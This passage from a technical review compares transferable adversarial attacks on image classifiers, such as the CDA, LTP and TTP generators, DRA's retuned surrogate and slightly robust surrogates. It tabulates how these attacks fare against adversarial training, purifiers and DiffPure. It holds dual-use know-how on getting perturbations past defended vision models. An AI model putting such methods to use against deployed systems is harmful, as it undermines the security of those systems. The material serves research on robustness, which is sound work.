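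In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) deliberately used a network too small to fit its task. It transforms the surrogate's gradient for a picture so that pixels in the same region change together. The network has only 12 parameters plus two for each region, and they trained it on at least 5,000 pictures. Although they did not train it to produce a universal pattern, its output was nearly the same for every picture. They attribute this to underfitting, meaning that the network is too limited to learn the details of each picture. Against nine defended classifiers, the resulting pattern raised error rates 15.6 points more than GAP's universal pattern and 9.6 points more than DIM.

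This is a clear case of a limited network producing a more transferable attack, but the result may not apply to ordinary classifiers or to much larger generators. In its simplest form, the underfitting explanation predicts that transfer should fall as training continues and the generator fits the surrogate more closely. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports the opposite for an ordinary classifier. Transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception ResNet v2 rose gradually over the ten passes of training on paintings, while the perturbations became less smooth and developed stronger local patterns.

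Smoothness by itself doesn't seem to explain transfer to ordinary models either. Blurring the output of a CDA generator trained on comics reduced its success on an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.7% to 87.7%, at a budget of 16. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the bird, car and aircraft images, blurring weakened CDA by 4 to 14 points with each of four surrogates. Blurring after training can also make the perturbation weaker, so these tests may slightly understate how well smooth patterns transfer. TTP's generator trains with the blur in place and can adapt to it.

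*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) gives some evidence that a network can help transfer without averaging over pictures. The attack searches for adversarial pictures in the latent space of a generative model, where a compact code represents each picture. The resulting perturbations are mostly low-frequency. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average success rate was 89.9%, 6.5 points above the best competing attack tested. DiffAttack also uses a generative model but transferred poorly in the same tests, so the paper concludes that the optimisation procedure matters too.

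### A per-image attack with a better surrogate

Some of the generators' apparent advantage comes from comparing them with weak per-image attacks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports that its fine-tuned per-image attacks matched or beat TTP and C-GSP when the surrogate was ResNet-50 and the unseen model was DenseNet-121 or VGG-16. The per-image attacks also held up better at a small budget. Such comparisons cover few target classes because training generators takes a lot of compute. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes that testing random target classes with four surrogates would require 4,000 TTP generators, so it uses ten classes instead.

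DRA is a stronger argument against the need for a generator, because it leaves the per-image attack alone and changes only the surrogate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, continued training an ImageNet classifier with an extra loss, averaged over the training pictures:

‖∇ log p(y|x)‖² + 2 tr(∇² log p(y|x))

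Here p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for the correct class, the gradients are with respect to the pixels, and tr sums the second derivatives for each pixel. Up to a constant, this expression equals the squared distance between the classifier's gradient and the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of its class. The attacker can therefore reduce the distance without knowing the true distribution of pictures. An attack on the retuned classifier should make a picture less typical of its class, which ought to cause any model to misclassify it.

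After this retuning, ordinary ten-step PGD transferred far better. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16.

| Unseen model | PGD, ordinary surrogate | PGD, retuned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 53.00% | 98.26% |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.62% | 99.56% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 17.60% | 92.56% |
| ViT | 3.82% | 58.46% |

These gains are as large as the one in the LTP test, and they involve no generator or averaging over pictures during the attack. Optimising each picture separately therefore doesn't necessarily make PGD transfer poorly. In terms of the linear example, the retuning may have shrunk both the image-specific part of the surrogate's gradient and the quirks that are the same on every picture. The first term of the loss penalises large gradients of any kind, so it could do this even if the classifier learned little about the distribution of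 pictures.

DRA doesn't rule out that data matters, however. The retuning takes 20 passes over the ImageNet training set, each taking 8 hours on a single graphics card. The attacker still learns from more than a million pictures, but the information goes into the surrogate's weights instead of a generator's. A next step would be to train a generator against the retuned surrogate. If it transferred no better than PGD, the generator's usual advantage would probably come from filtering out faults in the surrogate's gradient.

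### When a universal pattern does better

If a generator learns shared weaknesses and can also adapt to each picture, it should do at least as well as one fixed pattern. Naseer and colleagues write in the TTP paper that generative perturbations perform better than directly optimised universal noise, but their earlier results for CDA contain an exception. The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet at a budget of 10. The CDA range covers generators trained on paintings, comics and ImageNet.

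| Surrogate | Attacked model | Universal pattern | CDA generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 (the surrogate) | 78.3% | 99.6–99.8% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 73.1% | 99.0–99.6% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 47.9–58.2% |
| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 58.0% | 41.0–53.0% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 47.0% | 87.0–95.4% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 45.5% | 85.9–93.3% |

When the surrogate is either VGG network and the target is ResNet-152, the universal pattern beats all three generators. CDA's generators are about 21 points stronger than the universal pattern on VGG-16 and 26 points stronger on its close relative VGG-19, but weaker on ResNet-152. This may be because the generators became very good at exploiting weaknesses that only VGG networks have. Training on more pictures wouldn't prevent that, because those weaknesses are present on every picture.

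The comparison may not be fair, though. The figures for the universal pattern are identical to those Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, so the CDA researchers probably copied them instead of running the attack again. The ResNet-152 tested in 2016 may have had different weights and been easier to fool. If so, the universal pattern's lead of 5 to 17 points could disappear in a direct test.

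The exception also doesn't hold for every generator or every universal pattern. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests, LTP's generator reached 68.4% when transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, compared with 63.4% for the universal pattern. Two other universal attacks in the CDA comparison, FFF and AAA, reached only 27.8% and 45.3%. Using the same perturbation on every picture therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, and the loss also matters.

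### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Nakka and Salzmann's test changes two things at once. The generator trains on many pictures and produces its perturbations through a network, while PGD does neither. Four attacks would separate these differences if they all used the same surrogate, loss and layer:

| Attack | Averages over pictures | Uses a network |
|---|---|---|
| A free perturbation for each picture | no | no |
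| A new generator trained from scratch on each picture | no | yes |
| One free pattern for all pictures | yes | no |
| One generator for all pictures | yes | yes |

If averaging is the main reason for transfer, the universal pattern should transfer nearly as well as the shared generator, and the generators trained on single pictures should transfer about as badly as the free perturbations. If the network's tendency to produce certain patterns matters more, the single-picture generators should transfer well.

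The methods should also use equal amounts of computation. BIA's training makes about 1.2 million passes through the surrogate, which would allow each of the two per-image attacks 1,200 passes per picture on 1,000 test pictures. The whole experiment would therefore take about as much computation as training four BIA generators, which a university laboratory could easily manage.

A few variations would cover the remaining explanations:

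- **Data.** Train the shared pattern and the shared generator on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pictures of the same kind, with the same number of updates. Averaging predicts that transfer will level off.
- **Weak baselines.** Let the free perturbation average its gradients over resized copies and nearby points. If it catches up with the shared generator, the generator was only winning because its rival didn't average.
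- **Loss.** Repeat all four attacks with cross-entropy. If the order of the attacks changes, no single explanation will cover both CDA and LTP.
- **Quirks of the surrogate.** Train several copies of the surrogate from different random starting weights, and attack the copies as well as networks of other designs. A drop in success on the copies would reveal quirks of one set of weights, and any further drop on the other networks would point to quirks of the architecture.

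Each test should record the surrogate's loss as well as the fooling rate. When two attacks both fool the surrogate on more than 99% of pictures, only the loss can show whether the generator's better transfer came with a weaker attack on the surrogate.

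## How generators fare against robust models

A perturbation that fools almost every ordinary classifier may have little effect on a defended one. Some defences change how the classifier is trained, and others clean the image before the classifier receives it. Generators trained against ordinary surrogates get past several of these defences, but they have little effect on classifiers trained on strong adversarial examples.

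### What the defences do

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to a classifier's training data. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the defender runs PGD on the classifier's current weights in every round, then updates the weights to resist the result. The weights w minimise the average over training pictures of

max J_w(x + δ, y), over all perturbations δ of size at most r

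The defender chooses the radius r, which can be much smaller than the attacker's budget ε. The radius may limit the change to each pixel value, as ε does, or the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Researchers usually calculate this length with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A length of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 255.

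Ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues published in 2018, needs less computation than multi-step adversarial training because it uses perturbations from a single gradient step. Many of these are computed on other classifiers whose weights stay fixed. The classifier therefore trains on something like weak transfer attacks and never on multi-step attacks against its own weights.

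Two other training methods, stylised training and AugMix, weren't designed to defend against adversarial examples. Stylised training redraws ImageNet photographs in the style of paintings, which removes their original texture and makes the classifier rely more on shape. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each picture.

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a picture, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common label. It guarantees that the label won't change under small perturbations, but on ImageNet the guarantee covers only perturbations with a length of a few units at most. A perturbation that changes every value by 16 has a length of about 24, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the attacks discussed here.

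The remaining defences process the image before it reaches the classifier. JPEG compression and median blur discard fine detail. HGD and NRP are networks trained to remove adversarial noise. DiffPure adds random noise, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove that noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

### CDA's early success

The first tests on defended models were encouraging for attackers. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues attacked two Inception-v3 models and an Inception ResNet v2, all defended with ensemble adversarial training. They used an ordinary Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images.

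| Attack | Inception-v3, first model | Inception-v3, second model | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 24.2% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| DIM with smoothed gradients | 46.9% | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| CDA, comics | 39.3% | 46.8% | 23.3% |
| CDA, ImageNet | 55.4% | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| CDA, ImageNet, smoothed | 78.6% | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| CDA, paintings | 69.3% | 74.6% | 64.8% |
| CDA, paintings, smoothed | 85.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |

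CDA trained on paintings succeeded on 64.8% to 74.6% of pictures. Applying a slight Gaussian blur to the generator's output before projection raised this range to 75.9% to 85.2%. The average was 81.7%, compared with 43.8% for the best per-image attack. This is a gain of 38 points, or 86.5% in relative terms, though Naseer and colleagues call the 86.5% an absolute gain.

The choice of training pictures mattered much more against robust models than against ordinary ones. On the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, generators trained on paintings, comics and ImageNet all succeeded more than 97% of the time. On the ensemble-trained version, the success rate was 64.8% for paintings, 23.3% for comics and 36.4% for ImageNet.

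The results of a second test, on 5,000 pictures, look less dramatic. CDA trained on paintings raised the three models' error rates by 33 to 39 points, or by 43 to 48 with smoothing. The nearly universal pattern from *Regional Homogeneity* raised them by 25 to 33 points, so adapting the perturbation to each picture may not have helped much. GAP's generator raised them by at most 5.5 points.

Longer training steadily improved CDA's transfer to the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 but made its perturbations less smooth and weakened the attack on the ensemble-trained version. Blurring had the opposite effect, lowering success on the ordinary model from 99.8% to 97.6% and raising it on the ensemble-trained one from 64.8% to 75.9%. A blur 3 pixels wide worked best. Wider blurs weakened the attack on both models because they left a weaker perturbation after projection.

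The researchers therefore stopped training early when they attacked the ensemble-trained models. They chose the blur width, and perhaps the stopping point, using results on one of the attacked models. An attacker who can't query the unseen model would need a similar defended model to make these choices, so the published figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

These models are also a weak test of robustness. The only perturbations in their training are single-step noise from a few networks, and they offer little protection from a multi-step attack with access to their weights. Naseer and colleagues suggest that, as training continues, their generator converges on perturbations that such a model has already learned to resist. This would explain why training the generator for longer hurts and blurring helps. Smoothing the gradients nearly doubled DIM's success on two of the models and nearly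 tripled it on the third, which suggests that the models had learned to ignore a particular kind of fine noise.

### TTP against PGD-trained models

Naseer and colleagues later gave TTP a harder test. They trained generators against an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked other ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. An unseen model with the surrogate's architecture should be fairly easy to attack. The table gives targeted success, averaged over ten classes, at perturbation budgets of 16 and 32. The last column for each budget shows results for a generator trained against four ordinary ResNets of different depths.

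| Training of the attacked model | Clean accuracy | CDA, 16 | TTP, 16 | TTP, four surrogates, 16 | TTP, 32 | TTP, four surrogates, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.53% | 59.79% | 73.09% | 88.79% | 78.66% | 89.96% |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 74.59% | 75.93% | 87.40% | 92.96% | 91.27% | 94.15% |
| Stylised pictures only | 60.18% | 9.21% | 30.17% | 57.75% | 41.52% | 70.70% |
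| PGD, length 0.1 | 74.78% | 23.89% | 45.40% | 74.95% | 75.97% | 90.42% |
| PGD, length 0.5 | 73.16% | 1.18% | 1.99% | 7.62% | 30.94% | 58.25% |
| PGD, radius 0.5 | 73.73% | 2.10% | 4.63% | 14.23% | 46.82% | 70.22% |
| PGD, radius 1 | 72.05% | 0.39% | 0.56% | 1.24% | 16.35% | 34.21% |

Adversarial training with a radius of 1 almost stopped TTP at a perturbation budget of 16. The surrogate assigned the target class to 97.02% of the perturbed images, but the adversarially trained model did so for only 0.56%, or 1.24% when TTP used four surrogates.

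Training against changes of 1 protects a model from a generator's changes of 16, though it wouldn't if the attacker could run PGD on the model's own weights. A generator trained against an ordinary surrogate learns to produce patterns that ordinary classifiers respond to, and even slight adversarial training seems to make a classifier insensitive to many of them. The protection weakens at a budget of 32, where TTP reached 16.35% with one surrogate and 34.21% with four, but changes that large are much easier to see.

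Per-image attacks did no better. On the model trained with a radius of 0.5, those that Naseer and colleagues tested reached at most 0.6% at a budget of 16 and 4.7% at 32.

Training only on stylised images gave some protection, but clean accuracy was 16 points below the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.15%. Adding ordinary photographs to the training set restored most of the accuracy but removed most of the protection, raising TTP's success rate from 30.17% to 87.40%. The attack probably relies partly on texture, which a classifier can avoid using only if its training makes texture useless for telling classes apart.

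Generators may have a larger advantage over per-image attacks on these moderately robust models than on ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues ran the Logit attack from ResNet-50 and got 4.29% on the model trained only on stylised pictures, compared with 30.17% for TTP, and 23.08% on the AugMix model, compared with 73.09% for TTP. The two attacks had nearly tied on ordinary models in Zhao, Liu and Larson's tests. However, Zhu and colleagues' Logit attack was also weaker on an ordinary DenseNet-121 (57.78%, compared with 75.9% in those tests), so their settings may explain part of the gap.

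Filtering the input image was a weaker defence than PGD training. Naseer and colleagues tested four input filters on an ordinary VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, and TTP beat GAP and CDA against all of them. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 50 helped least, and a version of JPEG designed for neural networks did somewhat better. NRP resisted well at a perturbation budget of 16 but failed quickly as the budget grew. Median blur was the most effective at 32, but it lowered the two models' clean accuracy by 20 and 13 points, while NRP lowered it by less than 3 points on either model.

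### Five defences in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues included five defences in their benchmark: an adversarially trained model, randomised smoothing, HGD, NRP and DiffPure. The table gives error rates under untargeted attack at a budget of 16.

| Attack | Kind | Adversarial training | Smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | per-image | 40.0% | 26.8% | 8.8% | 53.1% | 15.8% |
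| I-FGSM | per-image | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| CDA | generator | 42.1% | 31.3% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| LTP | generator | 41.1% | 29.4% | 97.3% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| GE-AdvGAN | generator | 41.2% | 36.0% | 73.5% | 59.8% | 45.3% |
| dSVA | generator | 42.5% | 33.2% | 72.7% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| OPS | per-image | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | per-image, retuned surrogate | 70.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

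The adversarially trained model's error rate is 41.1% under LTP and 40.0% under a single gradient step, so the attack probably did not cause most of these errors.

The benchmark's tables don't include error rates on clean pictures, so they don't show exactly how many errors each attack adds. The lowest error rate under any attack gives a rough upper limit on a model's clean error rate, because an attack rarely corrects more errors than it causes. That limit is 38.4% for the adversarially trained model (under the generator ADA), 26.2% for the smoothed model, and below 9% for DiffPure. If the clean error rates are close to these limits, LTP adds only about 3 points on the adversarially trained and smoothed models. The clean error rates could be lower, but attacks as different as I-FGSM, ADA, CDA and dSVA all produce error rates between 38% and 43% on the adversarially trained model, which suggests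 that these attacks add few errors.

HGD, by contrast, gives almost no protection from LTP, which scores 97.3% against it, close to LTP's results on undefended convolutional networks. HGD was trained to remove noise from simple gradient attacks, and it still does this well, with I-FGSM scoring only 5.9%. Like ensemble adversarial training, it seems to resist mainly the kind of perturbation it was trained on.

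Results against the purifier NRP are harder to interpret. CDA and LTP cause error rates of about 70%, but even I-FGSM causes 42.3%, while dSVA, a much stronger attack on ordinary models, causes only 15.3%. These results also depend on the classifier behind the purifier, which isn't given in the benchmark's description of its settings.

Success against ordinary convolutional networks doesn't predict success against DiffPure. GE-AdvGAN and dSVA do worse than LTP on those networks but beat it by about 20 points on DiffPure. The noise that DiffPure adds may hide fine patterns more effectively than coarse ones. Results for TIM, a per-image attack that adds gradient smoothing to MI-FGSM, fit this explanation. The addition raises the error rate from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure and from 27.4% to 32.5% on the smoothed model. On the adversarially trained model, the rate rises only from 40.6% to 41.7%,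 so the blurring that worked well for CDA in 2019 does little there.

Targeted generators failed almost completely on the adversarially trained model. TTP and M3D each hit the target on 0.2% of pictures and AIM on 0.1%, about the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. None exceeded 0.4% on the smoothed model, 1.7% on DiffPure or 3.5% on NRP. HGD again failed to stop the attacks, with M3D hitting the target on 80.2% of pictures and TTP on 57.8%.

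L2T, the best targeted per-image attack on ordinary models, also reached only 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. OPS reached 45.2% on that model but only 19.7% on an ordinary VGG-16. No other attack in the benchmark's targeted tests came close to 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, so this result needs confirming.

### Slightly robust surrogates

If robust and ordinary classifiers rely on different patterns, one remedy is to attack a somewhat robust surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* by running the Logit attack on ResNet-50s adversarially trained against perturbations of different maximum lengths. The table gives targeted success rates on ordinary unseen models after 300 steps at a budget of 16.

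| Training length of the surrogate | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A surrogate trained against perturbations of length 0.1 worked best for attacking convolutional networks, and somewhat more robust surrogates worked better against ViT and CLIP. Making the surrogate even more robust weakened the attacks. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate doesn't use many of the fine patterns that ordinary models rely on, so the attack doesn't alter them.

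Researchers tested this explanation by altering pictures until the surrogate's last layer before the output represented each one much like a chosen target picture. They then measured the cosine similarity between an unseen model's representations of the altered picture and the target. On VGG-16 the similarity was 0.333 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.528 with one trained on perturbations of length 0.1, and 0.333 again with one trained at length 5. For most of the other models, the similarity rose and fell in much the same way. Slightly robust networks therefore seem to share more features with ordinary networks than ordinary networks share with each other.

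Springer and colleagues also attacked five models that had been adversarially trained on perturbations of length 3, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2. Perturbations from an ordinary surrogate didn't transfer to these models, but success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. An attacker therefore has to choose the surrogate to suit the target, because the best one for attacking an ordinary convolutional network is less robust than the best one for attacking a strongly defended model.

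Later work supports the benefit of slightly robust surrogates against ordinary models. *Everywhere Attack* describes them as an accepted technique. With a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the Logit attack had a 23.2% success rate against the transformer Swin, and attacking many regions of the picture at once raised this to 41.6%. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), plain untargeted PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 79.0% of pictures, a ConvNeXt-B on 68.0% and a ViT-B on 71.4%. The models had classified all the pictures correctly before the attack.

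*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) appears to contradict this. The study ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the others. Across nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5, and the researchers concluded that robustness was not a significant factor in transfer. But with ten surrogates, even a real correlation of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from chance. All ten were defended models, so the test doesn't compare robust surrogates with ordinary ones.

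### How DRA's retuned surrogate works

DRA also changes the surrogate. In the benchmark, it causes the highest untargeted error rate on the adversarially trained model, 70.8%, which is at least 32 points above the model's likely clean error rate.

Zhu and colleagues retune an ordinary classifier so that its gradient points towards more typical pictures of a class. Write a for the classifier's gradient, ∇ log p(y|x), and b for ∇ log q(x|y), where q is the true distribution of pictures in class y. The retuning should make the average squared distance between them small:

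E‖a − b‖² = E‖a‖² − 2E[a · b] + E‖b‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the classifier, so training can ignore it. The middle term contains b, which nobody knows. But b equals ∇q/q, so averaging over q cancels the denominator, and integration by parts then moves the derivative from q to a:

E[a · b] = ∫ a · ∇q dx = −∫ q tr(∇a) dx = −E[tr(∇² log p(y|x))]

This assumes that q falls to zero for extreme pixel values. The unknown distribution now appears only as an average, which the attacker can estimate from training pictures. The remaining expression is the loss given earlier.

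A picture 224 pixels wide has about 150,000 pixel values, so computing every second derivative would take far too long. Zhu and colleagues instead estimate the trace of H using a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, because the average of vᵀHv then equals the trace. For a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 1) gives 7 and (1, −1) gives 3, and their average is the trace, 5. One random vector per picture is enough in practice. The full training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus 6 times this extra loss.

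The derivation isn't exact for the networks Zhu and colleagues used. ResNet-50 contains ReLU units, which set negative activations to zero, so its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Integration by parts would need extra terms for those jumps, and the loss leaves them out. The method's success therefore doesn't prove that the surrogate has learned the true distribution of images.

DRA may work partly because its penalty on large gradients makes the surrogate slightly robust, since a classifier with small gradients generally changes its output less under small perturbations. Training DRA's surrogate without the trace term would show how much the gradient penalty helps by itself.

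Whatever the reason, retuning the surrogate greatly improves attacks on defended models. In Zhu and colleagues' untargeted tests on the ResNet-50 trained with a radius of 1, PGD succeeded on 2.88% of pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 63.16% with a retuned ResNet-50, and 33.10% with a retuned DenseNet-201. In targeted tests on the same defended model, the retuned ResNet-50 gave 24.22%. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 1.24% for TTP using four surrogates. With ResNet-50 alone, TTP reached 0.56%.

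### Generators trained against robust surrogates

These results came from per-image attacks, and it isn't known whether generators would gain as much. GAP, CDA, LTP, BIA, TTP and M3D all used surrogates without adversarial training, and published generators trained against a fixed, adversarially trained classifier are hard to find. There is no obvious obstacle to building one, since training a generator requires only gradients from the surrogate. Springer and colleagues note that a slightly robust surrogate can replace an ordinary one in almost any transfer attack.

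*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) uses an adversarially trained autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, as the surrogate. During training, a single-step attack disturbs each picture and the autoencoder learns to restore it. This training needs only a small set of unlabelled pictures, whereas adversarially training an ImageNet classifier takes a large labelled dataset and much more computation.

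The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes Adversarial Example Games, which trains a generator against a classifier of the kind the attacker expects to face. This surrogate classifier trains alongside the generator, so the generator has to fool a model that adapts to its attacks. A finished robust model, by contrast, stays fixed while the generator trains.

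Training LTP or TTP against Springer and colleagues' ResNet-50s would test this directly. The attacker would probably need several generators, or one trained against surrogates with different levels of robustness, because the best adversarial training radius for a surrogate depends on the unseen model. The best layer for LTP to attack might also change, since adversarial training alters the surrogate's features.
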